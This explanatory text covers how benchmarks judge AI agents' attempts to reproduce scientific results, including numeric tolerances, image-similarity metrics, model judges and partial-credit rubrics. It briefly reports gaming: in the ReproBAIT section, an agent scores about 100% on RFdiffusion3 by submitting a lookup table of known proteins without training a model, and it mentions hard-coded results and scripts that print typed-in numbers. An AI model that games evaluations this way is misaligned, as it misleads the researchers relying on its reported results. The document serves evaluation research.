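To save time, Kim and colleagues shortened the training in some experiments. This could make the 5% limit too easy to meet, because a faulty training function may need many steps before its results drift from the correct ones. To check this, they graded one set of GPT-4o's attempts with both the short and full experiments. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one, and about 95% of those that passed the full version also passed the short one.

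Whether an attempt passes a percentage tolerance also depends on how the paper expresses its result. Suppose a published classifier labels 95% of images correctly and the reproduced one labels 93% correctly. The difference is 2.1% of the original value, so the attempt passes a 5% rule. If the paper had reported the error rate instead, the two values would be 5% and 7%, a difference of 40%, and the same attempt would fail. The problem is worse for values near zero, where a tiny absolute difference can be several times the original value.

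### Tolerances from the papers' authors

The people who did the original analysis may know best how much a correct result can vary. For *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to supply a tolerance for each result in their own astrophysics papers. Despite its name, the benchmark tests reimplementation, because agents work with the papers' own data. It has 111 tasks from 20 papers, and most of the tasks were written by an author of the source paper. Agents receive the paper's text with the relevant values masked.

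Three of the tasks show why one percentage would not suit them all:

- One asks how many stars in a catalogue meet four criteria. The answer is 864,268. A 5% tolerance would allow an error of about 43,000 stars, which could easily hide a wrong criterion.
- Another asks for the three most common masses among merging black holes, with a median and two bounds for each. The agent has to get all nine numbers right, and they come from random samples of a statistical model.
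- The hardest asks for the typical error of a method for simulating gravity, tested on randomly placed particles. The answer is 0.000011, and a different random placement could shift it.

An agent earns credit for a task only if every value falls within its tolerance. The benchmark averages these results by paper, so a paper with many tasks counts no more than one with few. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, at 22%, although it produced an answer for 88% of the tasks.

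Author-supplied tolerances depend on each author's judgement, so some may be stricter than others. One way to check whether they are too lenient is to see how often guesses pass. Ye and colleagues made agents answer without running code. Depending on the model and its settings, the agents got between 1.8% and 8.3% right, through memory or luck, so the tolerances reject most guesses. But OpenAI's o3 got about 8% right without running code and only 16% with its tools, so a low score could include a fair number of answers that needed no analysis. The researchers say they saw no evidence of guessing in the final runs with tools.

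### Three measures for one coefficient

Kohler and colleagues apply several rules to the same results. Their grader compares each cell that an agent has filled in with the printed value. It checks whether the sign is right and gives a letter grade based on the percentage difference:

| Grade | Points | Difference from the printed value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | less than 2% |
| B | 4 | 2% to 20% |
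| C | 3 | 20% to 40% |
| D | 2 | 40% to 60% |
| E | 1 | 60% or more, or the wrong sign |
| F | 0 | no usable value |

For regression coefficients, the researchers also divide the difference by the paper's standard error. They use 1.96 standard errors as the threshold because a 95% confidence interval extends that far on each side of the estimate.

These measures can rank two attempts in opposite orders. For example, a small study and a large one might both report a coefficient of 0.50. The small study's standard error is 0.10, and an agent reproduces its coefficient as 0.56. The large study's standard error is 0.004, and the agent gets 0.509.

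| Rule | Small study, 0.56 | Large study, 0.509 |
|---|---|---|
| Same value when rounded to two decimals | fail | fail |
| Same sign | pass | pass |
| Within 15% | pass (12%) | pass (1.8%) |
| Within 5% | fail | pass |
| Letter grade | B | A |
| Within 1.96 standard errors | pass (0.6) | fail (2.25) |

By percentage, the large study's attempt is much closer. By standard errors, the small study's attempt is closer, and the large study's attempt fails.

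### What a standard error measures here

Sampling error can't explain a difference between a reproduced coefficient and the published one, even when the difference is within 1.96 standard errors. A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary if the researchers drew new samples of the same size, but a reproduction uses the original sample. A correct reimplementation of an ordinary regression should therefore return 0.50 in both studies, whatever their standard errors. The agent that got 0.56 for the small study must have done something differently, such as dropping some respondents or adding a control variable.

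The standard error instead helps show how much the discrepancy matters. The small study's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.70, so a reader who learned that the coefficient was really 0.56 would draw much the same conclusion. The large study's interval runs from 0.492 to 0.508, so 0.509 lies just outside it. Even then, the difference may be too small to matter in practice, depending on what the coefficient describes.

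Some analyses do have noise of their own, for example because they resample the data at random. Its size depends on the number of random draws, which researchers can increase without collecting new data. They can measure this noise by repeating the analysis with different seeds, as CORE-Bench does for its interval, but not from the coefficient's standard error.

A rule based on standard errors is also lenient towards imprecise studies. Suppose a paper reports 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10, and an agent gets 0.10. The difference is 1.5 standard errors, so the attempt passes. But the agent's estimate is 60% smaller and, with the same standard error, is not statistically significant. An agent that did no analysis and entered zero everywhere would still match most coefficients that are not significant at the 5% level, because these usually lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

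### How well agents rebuilt the tables

Kohler and colleagues started with 109 papers examined by the Institute for Replication, a network that checks social-science research. They kept the 48 economics and political science papers that the institute had fully reproduced and that had usable data and tables. These papers contain 222 tables with 14,214 filled cells, including 5,149 regression coefficients. The original code is mostly in Stata or R, and the agents wrote a new Python script for each table. The researchers checked the runs for leaked or hard-coded results and left figures out of the main comparison.

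Of the seven combinations of model and scaffold tested, the three with the highest sign agreement gave coefficients with the same sign as the original in about 85% to 91% of cases, and the weakest did so in 75%. Most published coefficients in the sample are positive, so an agent that always guessed "positive" would be right 68% of the time. The weakest combination achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over this baseline, and the best achieved almost three quarters.

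The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, also placed over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original. The worst combination placed more than half within that range. Exact matches after rounding were rarer, though the strongest models achieved them for more than 40% of coefficients.

These percentages leave out coefficients the agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was assessed on. If the missing ones counted as failures, its sign agreement would fall from 91% to about 78%, and the share within 1.96 standard errors could be as low as about 70%. The letter grades in the main results also exclude missing values. When the researchers included them, a different combination came first at the level of whole papers.

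#### From cells to papers

A table's grade is the average of its cells' points, converted back to a letter, and a paper's grade is calculated from its tables in the same way. An average of 4.5 is enough for an A, so a table still gets an A if seven of its eight cells earn an A and the other has the wrong sign, or if half its cells are up to 20% off. Even with this lenient grading, no combination earned an A on more than about a quarter of tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. For whole papers, the highest shares were about a fifth for an A and 63% for an A or B.

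Very small coefficients need a separate rule, since percentages are unstable near zero. When the original is smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, the grade depends on the absolute difference instead, and a difference below 0.002 earns an A if the sign is right. The grade can therefore jump at the 0.001 boundary. An agent that reports 0.0028 gets an A if the original is 0.0009, but an E if the original is 0.0011. Coefficients this small can still matter, because a paper may measure income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

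Some coefficients were very far from the original, and an informal inspection suggested that most of these cases came from mismatched units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. The grader can rescale a value that is off by about a power of ten, but the researchers say their comparison missed some cases.

The reference values may also contain small errors, because a language model read them from images of the papers' pages. In a check of 24 tables, the model read the upright ones perfectly but occasionally got the second or third decimal place wrong in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages. An exact-match rule would mark a correct reproduction as wrong whenever the reference value contained such a mistake. A 2% threshold would prevent many of these false fails.

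#### Why the numbers differed

For tables that scored below a B, the language model that looked for causes traced more than three quarters of the differences to a specific source. Faulty descriptions in the papers were the most common source, followed by the agents' own errors. Other differences arose because data were missing or because the system's first step had summarised the paper badly. The human auditors confirmed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but they were less sure about the causes.

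Agents had to guess because of the missing party number described earlier, and they had to guess again when a paper reported an F-statistic without specifying which version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used the version that a Python library offered and got a D, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out which version the authors' Stata command produces and got a B.

In such cases, the grade partly measures whether the agent's guess matches the authors' unstated choice. With a wider tolerance, some unlucky guesses would pass, but so would mistakes of the same size. The better agents had fewer differences of this kind, which suggests they were better at guessing what social scientists usually do.

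Effort may also have affected the results. GPT-5.4 got the sign right 91% of the time in OpenCode but only 75% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold. With OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other combination of model and scaffold. Among runs on the same paper, generating twice as much text went with a grade about 0.17 points higher. The agents chose how much to write, so this doesn't show that making them write more would raise their grades.

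#### The agents' own variation

The researchers ran two of the agents three times each on 20 of the papers. More than 80% of tables received grades within one step of each other across the three runs. Individual coefficients were less stable. Between 25% and 32% of the pairs of coefficients from repeated runs of the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

The data and instructions were the same each time, so this variation comes mainly from the agents' decisions about how to do the analysis. It is far larger than the rounding differences that `isclose` was meant to cover. A prediction interval for an agent's next attempt would often be too wide to be a useful tolerance. The variation also makes small gaps between agents hard to interpret, and Kohler and colleagues advise caution about them.

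### Matching the original's performance

Sometimes the result to reproduce is a working tool, and the number to compare is its performance. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build and train three biological AI tools from published descriptions. Each agent got training data, 12 hours with one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The score, called reproduction fidelity, is the new tool's performance as a percentage of the released tool's on the same measure. The table shows the average scores of four agents that had the full paper, and the score of the original training code under the same limits.

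| Tool | Measure | Lowest and highest agent | Original training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | how much of the natural sequence it recovers | 76.7% and 109.5% | 89% |
| A closed-source tool that designs molecules | share of molecules that are chemically valid | 99.2% and 100.7% | not available |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | share of structures that pass a computer test of whether a protein could fold that way | 0% and 99.6% | 0% |

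A 5% tolerance in both directions would reject Claude Opus 5's score of 109.5% on ProteinMPNN as too different from the original, while a minimum threshold would accept it. The threshold makes more sense here because the aim was to learn whether an agent can recreate a capability. But a higher score does not mean a better tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think the agents optimised more heavily for this one measure than the original developers did.

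A standard of 100% is not always right either. With the same time and hardware, ProteinMPNN's own training code reached only 89% of the released tool's performance. If the pass mark were 95%, a faithful rerun of that code would fail, and so would Kimi K3, which did better than the code with an average of 92%.

A percentage point also means different things for different tools. One attempt at the molecule designer scored 101.8%. Since no tool can produce more than 100% valid molecules, the original's share must have been about 98%. Almost any competent attempt will score close to 100% on such a measure, so the score barely distinguishes a good reproduction from a mediocre one.

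The RFdiffusion3 results show a more serious problem, which is that an agent can score well without reproducing the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but between 86% and 98% of its structures were nearly identical to known proteins because it had submitted a lookup table instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts reached 58% and 60%, but almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, a common protein element found in 98 of the released tool's 100 structures. The researchers count none of the attempts on this tool as a clear reproduction. They suggest that future versions set a threshold for each tool in advance. That would settle what counts as close enough, but no threshold on this measure could accept the released tool and reject all the lookup tables, because some of them scored higher than the tool.

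## When does a figure that looks right count as a match?

Papers often present their main result as a figure without printing the numbers behind it. A grader then has to compare the figures by eye or by software, or find another way to check the result. Comparing figures is difficult because two of them can differ in thousands of pixels and show the same result, or look almost identical and support opposite conclusions.

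### How much a picture can show

How precisely a grader can compare values in a figure depends on the figure's axes and resolution. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 1 and is 400 pixels high, each pixel covers 0.0025, so a grader can't reliably tell 0.870 from 0.871. An axis of the same height from 0.8 to 0.9 would be ten times as precise. On a logarithmic axis of that height from 1 to 1,000,000, one pixel is a change of about 3.5% (a factor of 10^(6/400)), so the grader can't tell whether a value is within 2% of the original. Shrinking the image makes the comparison less precise.

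Styling changes have the opposite effect. A new background colour alters almost every pixel and a new axis range moves every curve, but neither changes the data.

An invented figure shows how this affects different grading methods. In the figure, a paper compares the accuracy of a new image classifier with that of an older baseline as the training set grows. The figure is 600 pixels wide and 400 high, and its vertical axis runs from 0 to 1. A blue line shows the new method and an orange line shows the baseline, each two pixels thick. The blue line is 0.005 higher throughout, ending at 0.870 while the orange line ends at 0.865. The paper claims that the new method is more accurate.

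In an agent's reproduction, the two lines have swapped places. The baseline ends at 0.870 and the new method at 0.865, which contradicts the paper's claim. The reproduction still looks right because a difference of 0.005 is only two pixels, and in both figures the lines touch and look like a single two-coloured stripe.

### Measuring how similar two images are

The simplest graders compute a similarity score from the pixels. Three measures are common:

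- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each pixel with the one in the same position in the other image. The grader squares the differences and averages them to get the mean squared error (MSE). PSNR is then 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE), where 255 is the highest value of a colour channel in an ordinary image. Its unit is the decibel, and a higher value means that the images are more alike.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
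- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained on pictures and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. It aims to match human perception, and a lower value means that the images are more alike.

The table gives the PSNR for the reversed figure and for two harmless changes to the original. The calculation uses the default blue and orange of the plotting library Matplotlib and ignores axis labels.

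| Change to the published figure | Pixels changed | PSNR | Does the claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two lines swap places | 1% | 24.0 | no |
| The axis runs from 0.5 to 1 | 2% | 21.2 | yes |
| The background is light grey instead of white | 99% | 20.2 | yes |

By this measure, the figure with the reversal is the closest to the original, even though it is the only wrong one. Any threshold that accepts the two harmless changes will also accept the reversal.

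SSIM would not help much. It usually compares patches 11 pixels high. The two lines together are four pixels thick, so where they slope gently, only about 14 of the 400 patches in a column touch them. Even if all of those scored zero, the average would still be about 0.96. LPIPS may penalise small shifts less, but it doesn't account for which colour stands for which method.

These measures make more sense when the task is to copy an image. In *From Pixel to Coding*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write code that redraws a scientific figure. Their benchmark, FigCodeBench, has 6,194 figure-code pairs in Python, Matlab, R and LaTeX. When the original code read data from a local file, they replaced the data with simulated values so that the code would run anywhere. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce a figure's appearance, but not whether it could repeat the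 experiment.

Chen and colleagues combine PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and a measure of colour difference into one score. They convert each to a common scale and take the geometric mean, so that a very good result on one measure can't fully make up for a bad one on another. On their scale for PSNR, the reversed figure would score 0.94 and the one with the grey background 0.90. They also have three models rate each pair of images from 0 to 100 for chart type, layout, text, data and style. A grader of scientific reproductions would usually want to ignore style.

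Image measures are also more useful when the benchmark fixes the styling in advance. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 tasks written by experts, many of which involve three-dimensional images of subjects such as molecules, fluid flows and medical scans. The instructions specify details such as the camera position and colours, and the team excluded tasks with several equally reasonable results. The benchmark uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only for tasks where it controls the camera, lighting and background, and averages each measure over a front, a side and a diagonal view.

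Even then, an image can score high on similarity and still contain substantial errors. On the tasks that use ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 both had an SSIM of 0.92, but their overall scores were only 63 and 60 out of 100. The overall score also partly reflects efficiency, so errors in the images don't explain the whole gap. But Ai and colleagues describe failures such as missing flow lines and wrong colour mappings, which may affect only a small part of an image.

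The reported similarity scores also depend on how many images an agent produced. To keep agents from gaining by skipping difficult tasks, the researchers multiply the average PSNR and SSIM by the share of tasks completed, and adjust LPIPS similarly. ChatVis, an agent built for ParaView, completed about 44% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and had an adjusted SSIM of 0.44. The images it did produce must have been very similar to the references, so its low score mainly reflects missing images.

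### Asking questions about the figure

A benchmark can ask the agent what its figure shows instead of comparing images, so colours, fonts and axis ranges don't matter. CORE-Bench and SocSci-Repro-Bench do this. Some of SciVisAgentBench's tasks also have multiple-choice or yes/no answers, which a simple program can check.

The reversed figure passes if the question is whether accuracy rises with more training data, but fails if the question is which method is more accurate with the largest training set. To test the paper's claim, a benchmark builder has to write a question whose answer depends on whether that claim holds. One question rarely covers everything a figure shows.

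Questions with few possible answers are also easy to answer by guessing. An agent that chose between the two methods at random would be right half the time, and it might do better by guessing a line's label from the default order of plot colours. Asking for the difference between the two final accuracies would make guessing harder and reveal the reversal, since the answer should be +0.005 and the agent would report −0.005.

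The method can also fail an agent that draws the right figure but then misreads it. Misreading was common in the 2024 tests of CORE-Bench. The invented figure would be especially hard to read because its lines touch. The benchmark can reduce this problem by letting the agent answer from the data it plotted.

### Having a model compare the two pictures

Another option is a model judge, a language model that grades the figure and, in this case, can also read images. It can ignore a change of colour and still detect a missing curve. *ASTROVISBENCH* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for astronomy. Its 864 tasks come from 110 notebooks, which are documents that combine code, text and figures. In half of the tasks a model processes data, and in the other half it draws a figure from processed data. The notebooks are tutorials and worked examples, not papers, but the judge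 still has to decide whether a figure matches the original.

The judge gets the request, both figures and the code that drew them, and chooses one of three grades:

- "No error" means that the new figure conveys the same key information as the original. In one example, the model's figure had an extra colour gradient that did not affect its scientific value.
- "Minor error" means that small changes to the code or a clearer request would fix the figure. One model used the right data but transformed the coordinates incorrectly, so the area covered by a sky survey appeared off-centre.
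- "Major error" means that the figure conveys very different information. In one case, the code performed the wrong mathematical operation and did not show the requested image.

The reversed figure should count as a major error because it shows the baseline performing better, but a judge might not notice. The judge's instructions are to rely mainly on the images, and the plotting code could be the same as for a correct figure if the mistake happened earlier in the analysis.

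#### How astronomers set the standard

Five professional astronomers with PhDs helped to develop the grades and guidelines in about six hours of group discussion. They then graded 270 figures, two for each of 135 tasks. All five graded the figures for the same 30 tasks, to measure how well they agreed. Even with shared guidelines, they often disagreed about how serious an error was. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, and the correlation between pairs of astronomers was 0.69.

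Joseph and colleagues tested five models as judges on these 30 tasks and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose grades had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the five astronomers' grades. The correlation between individual astronomers was lower, at 0.69, but an average is less noisy than one person's grades. A sixth astronomer who agreed with the others as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the average, so the judge did about as well as one more astronomer would have. The 0.82 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose the judge and to measure its performance.

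The astronomers also found that some apparently stylistic choices carry meaning. Models often did not follow conventions for the order of sky coordinates or magnitudes on an axis. Brighter objects have lower magnitudes, so astronomers often reverse the magnitude axis. A grader that ignored axis direction would miss such mistakes, but one that penalised every difference would reject many good figures.

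The models tested in 2025 often failed before such details mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best results, but the judge found only 15.7% of its attempts free of errors. Another 25.9% had minor errors and 28.5% had major ones. In the rest, the code crashed or did not produce exactly one figure.

#### The study with 12 visualisation experts

In SciVisAgentBench, the judge scores a picture from 0 to 10 on each criterion in a rubric written by experts, rather than giving the whole picture one grade. To check whether the judge's scores can be trusted, Ai and colleagues asked 12 experts in scientific visualisation to score the same images on the same criteria. The study covered 21 tasks, and each expert gave 65 scores.

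The researchers removed two experts who consistently differed from the rest, which raised Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, from 0.67 to 0.72. They then compared three models' scores with the average of the remaining ten experts' scores and chose Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' and differed from them by about 1.5 points on average. Removing the two experts may have made the standard more reliable, but they could also have had a legitimate difference of opinion. The study doesn't show how well the models would have matched all 12.

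The models agreed with one another (alpha of 0.82) more than the experts did. That makes their scores more repeatable but not necessarily more correct, because different models can make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that models matched experts best on explicit, visible criteria, such as whether a structure had the right colour. The models were less reliable when they had to assess overall quality or reason through several steps.

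A judge can also reach a correlation of 0.8 largely by separating obvious failures from good images, which most graders can do, so the score is little evidence that it can catch near misses. To catch the reversed figure, the judge has to notice which of two touching lines is higher. A rubric that includes "the blue line is above the orange line" directs the judge to the right detail, but the judge still has to be able to see it. If the benchmark halves the size of the image before sending it to the judge, the gap between the two values shrinks to one pixel.

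### Grading the experiment as well as the figure

A figure can also be right for the wrong reasons. Comparing images can't reveal this, so the grader in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) examines the experiment. The paper's benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. The agent gets a paper with one results figure and its caption removed, and has an hour and part of a graphics processor to recreate the figure. It can use the internet but must not look up the original paper or code based on it. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

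A language model writes a separate rubric for each task. It doesn't see the missing figure, because Falck and colleagues wanted the rubric to focus on the paper's claims instead of axis ranges, formatting and exact values. The rubric has five parts:

- how closely the new figure matches the original visually
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
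- whether the agent made good use of its computing time
- whether it followed the rules and avoided cheating

The judge, a coding agent built on GPT-5.5, sees the original figure and the code, logs and results of the agent being tested. It has ten minutes to examine them and can rerun the code. It scores each part from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the average.

This approach can catch problems that a grader couldn't see from the figure alone. For example, one figure was supposed to test how well models of the forces between atoms work when the temperature changes. An agent built on GPT-5.5 generated both sets of data with code that had no temperature setting, so the temperature change labelled on the axis never took place.

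#### How the rubric treats a reversed result

One of Replica's published rubrics covers a comparison similar to the one in the invented figure. The paper claims that an LSTM, an early type of neural network, learns precise timing with less training if it has extra internal connections. If the agent's figure shows the network without them doing as well or better, and the agent doesn't acknowledge the contradiction, the attempt scores 0 on whether it supports the claim. But if the result differs because the agent had to run a smaller experiment, the attempt can score 1 as long as the figure shows the comparison and the agent's report clearly states the problem.

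Under a similar rubric, the reversed figure could score 0 for the claim and 1 for each of the other parts, averaging 0.8 even though the paper's main result did not hold. With an honest explanation, it might score higher. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward careful work, and Falck and colleagues use the scores to train an agent. But someone who wants to know whether the claim was reproduced needs to see the claim's score separately.

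The rubric can also penalise a correct figure. The model that writes the rubric can't see the original figure, so it has to infer what the figure contains. For the LSTM task, it inferred from the paper's other figures that each network should have its own curve, and it gave a figure with only one curve as an example of a 0.5 for visual match. If the original had only one curve, a faithful reproduction could lose marks. The judge sees the original and might correct the error, but it would have to depart from the rubric to do so.

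#### How well the judge agreed with people

Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had PhDs or were completing them to rank agents' attempts at the same figure. They told the researchers to focus on the science, and that colours, axis ranges and layout did not have to match the original. The researchers could read the paper and each agent's code, results and logs, but did not know which agent had made which attempt.

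In the first study, 19 people ranked attempts at ten tasks, producing 76 rankings of six attempts each. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau converts to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, which is about 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
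|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge with the rubric | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge with the rubric and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| The judge with a general prompt and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The low agreement between people and the judge is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. To test whether the rubric was better than a general prompt, they picked tasks on which the two versions of the judge disagreed most. Both versions would probably have matched people more closely on randomly chosen tasks. The results are therefore not comparable with the correlations of about 0.8 in the other two benchmarks. Another difference is that people in those benchmarks assessed individual images or criteria instead of ranking whole attempts.

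The study provides only weak evidence that the rubric helps. When the two versions of the judge disagreed about a pair of attempts, people agreed with the version that used the rubric 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.11). People also disagreed with one another a lot, so there was no clear standard for the judge to match.

A second study used tasks on which the judge scored an attempt by Faraday, the agent the researchers trained, at least 0.2 higher than attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. People ranked Faraday's attempt first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. So people usually agreed with the judge when its scores differed widely, but small differences may mean little.

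### Comparing the data behind the figure

The most direct way to avoid the problems of images is to compare the numbers the agent plotted. Kohler and colleagues' figure tasks would allow this. A language model describes the axes and structure of the original figure without revealing its data, and writes a short plotting script. The agent produces only the data, which the script turns into a figure. Every attempt has the same styling, so any difference between two attempts must come from the data.

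Kohler and colleagues graded the reproduced figures with a model that can read images, but left figures out of their main results because they were not sure that such a model could grade them fairly and consistently. The grades run from A for a figure that is visually indistinguishable from the original, through C for one that is recognisable but has noticeable gaps, to F for one that is missing or blank. In the one example they show, from a study of racial diversity and public opinion, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold reproduced the main trends, with some visible differences.

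Comparing data requires the original data points, which the paper may not provide. If the original code is available, the benchmark's builders can run it and save the values just before plotting. Otherwise, they have to read the values off the published image, and its resolution again limits their precision. In the invented figure, an error of one pixel in each line would be enough to make the two curves appear equal. Where one line covers another, they can't recover the hidden values from the image.

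For their data-processing tasks, Joseph and colleagues run both the original code and the model's code, save the variables, and check how many of those needed for the figure have the right values. Models can rank differently on this measure than on whether their code runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code crashed in 31% of these tasks and o3-mini's in 51%, but o3-mini scored higher for correct variables, at 0.69 against 0.60. The method can't check every variable, because the software can't save some types to a file.

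SciVisAgentBench also has tasks for which the grader checks data instead of an image. If the task is to find special points in a field, such as its peaks and valleys, a program matches the agent's points with the correct ones and scores how close they are. For ParaView tasks, a program can also check the saved settings, such as the value the agent used to draw a surface.

#### Why accurate data can still contradict the claim

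The reversed figure can pass even when the data are compared. The new method's final accuracy is 0.865 instead of 0.870, a difference of about 0.6%, and the baseline is off by about the same amount. Under the rule Kohler and colleagues use for tables, both values would get an A. Every other point on the curves would probably pass too, because the lines are only 0.005 apart throughout.

The grader would catch the reversal if it compared the difference between the methods, which is +0.005 in the paper and −0.005 in the reproduction. Likewise, for any figure meant to show a comparison, such as a gap between groups or the point where two curves cross, the benchmark has to calculate that quantity and set a tolerance for it.

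A strict test of the difference can fail correct work, though. Suppose the new method really is 0.005 better on average, but each method's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the variation is independent and roughly normal, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.0057, and about one faithful rerun in five will show the baseline ahead at the final point. Such a reversal is better evidence that the paper drew a conclusion from too few runs than that the agent made a mistake. The benchmark's builders can check for this by running the original code several times, and they should not use the order of the curves as a test if it changes from run to run.

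A good reproduction can also fail a data comparison because the agent measured accuracy at different training-set sizes, smoothed the curves differently or reported percentages instead of fractions. A program can convert units and interpolate between points, but only if the benchmark's builders anticipated these differences.

### Data, shape or claim

These methods test different things, so a benchmark has to state whether a pass is supposed to show that the plotted values match, that the figure has the same general shape, or that the paper's claim holds. None of these is simply a stricter version of the others. The table compares the reversed figure with an experiment in which the agent used less training data and got final accuracies of 0.71 for the new method and 0.68 for the baseline.

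| What the benchmark tests | Example of a rule | Reversed figure | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Both final values are within 2% of the original | pass | fail |
| Shape | Both curves rise and then level off | pass | pass |
| Claim | The new method is more accurate at the end | fail | pass |

A benchmark that allows smaller experiments, as Replica does, can't sensibly require the same values. One that reruns the original code at full scale can require them, and would lose information by checking only the general shape. If a benchmark tests the claim, its designers should write down the claim and how large the difference has to be before any agent attempts the task. For the invented figure, they might require the new method to lead by an average of at least 0.002 over five runs. Graders would need the agent's numbers to check this, because a difference of 0.002 is less than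 one pixel in the figure.

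## How should partly successful attempts be scored, and who should judge them?

An agent may reproduce three of a paper's tables and get the fourth wrong, or write sound code that never produces a result. A benchmark can use all-or-nothing scoring, which passes an attempt only if every part is right, or it can give partial credit for each correct part, usually with more points for the more important parts.

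Suppose a task has four questions, and an agent has an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly. With partial credit, it scores 95% on average, but it answers all four correctly only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Researchers can use the first figure to judge how far to trust any single answer, and the second to judge how often a complete set will be free of errors.

The gap can be much wider when the parts are stages of one experiment. Suppose an agent's code looks correct and runs to the end, but none of its results match the paper's. Its score depends entirely on the rule:

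| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0% |
| Weight 1 for code, 1 for execution, 2 for matching results | 50% |
| Weight 2 for code, 1 for execution, 1 for matching results | 75% |
| Only the code counts | 100% |

A developer might reasonably prefer a score of 75% to 0% for this attempt, because fixing it may take less work than starting again. But a reader who sees a reproduction score of 75% will probably assume most of the results matched.

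### How PaperBench adds up 8,316 criteria

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, use partial credit in great detail. Their benchmark, developed at OpenAI, asks agents to reimplement 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and writes all the code from scratch. It can use the web but not the authors' own code, and it does not see the rubric. Scoring then takes four steps:

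1. The agent submits its code with a script that should regenerate the paper's results.
2. The benchmark copies the submission to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and runs the script there, for up to 12 hours.
3. A model judge marks each criterion in the paper's rubric as passed or failed.
4. A program combines these marks into a score between 0% and 100%.

Rerunning the script distinguishes results the script produces from result files the agent saved earlier, but it can't rule out a script that prints numbers the agent typed into it.

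The criteria fall into three types. The examples below paraphrase the rubric for a paper on what language models forget when developers update them, and the counts are totals for all 20 papers.

| Type | Example | What the judge sees, besides the documentation and the script | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code generates predictions on a test set and scores them | Source code | 3,674 (44%) |
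| Execution | The script evaluated a method on every combination of model and dataset, and recorded the scores | Source code and the log of the rerun | 4,076 (49%) |
| Result match | The scores show that removing one component makes the method worse in every set-up | The log and the files from the rerun | 566 (7%) |

The rubric is a tree. The whole paper is at the top, the main contributions are below it, and the branches divide until each ends in a criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Every item has a weight relative to its neighbours, and its score is the weighted average of the items below it.

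Suppose a paper has two contributions, a new training method with weight 3 and a smaller analysis with weight 1. The method has one criterion each for code, execution and results, weighted 2, 1 and 1. An agent that passes the code and execution criteria earns 75% for the method. If it never starts the analysis, its total is (3 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 56%. Matching the method's result would have added only about 19 percentage points.

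Because of this averaging, the number of criteria in a branch doesn't determine how much the branch counts. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963 criteria and another has 69, but each contributes one twentieth of the final score.

Each paper's rubric took several weeks to make. Two engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

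### What the early scores consisted of

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main test in early 2025, at 21.0%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its score is now mainly useful as an example of what can make up a partial score. Claude earned 35.4% of the available credit for code development, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for matching results, so almost all of its score came from code that looked right to the judge.

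Code development must carry about 57% of the weight for these scores of 35.4%, 1.8% and 0.7% to average 21.0%. An agent that wrote flawless code but never ran it could therefore score above 50%.

A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the rerun and grades only the code criteria. The agent then needs no graphics processor, and the cost of grading one attempt falls from about $66 to $10. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold.

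The variant may not rank attempts in the same order as the original benchmark, which limits its usefulness more than its higher scores do. For o1, the correlation between the variant's scores and the original's was only 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other, even though code criteria contribute heavily to both. Starace and colleagues recommend the variant only as a noisy first indication.

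### How far can a judge's mistakes move the total?

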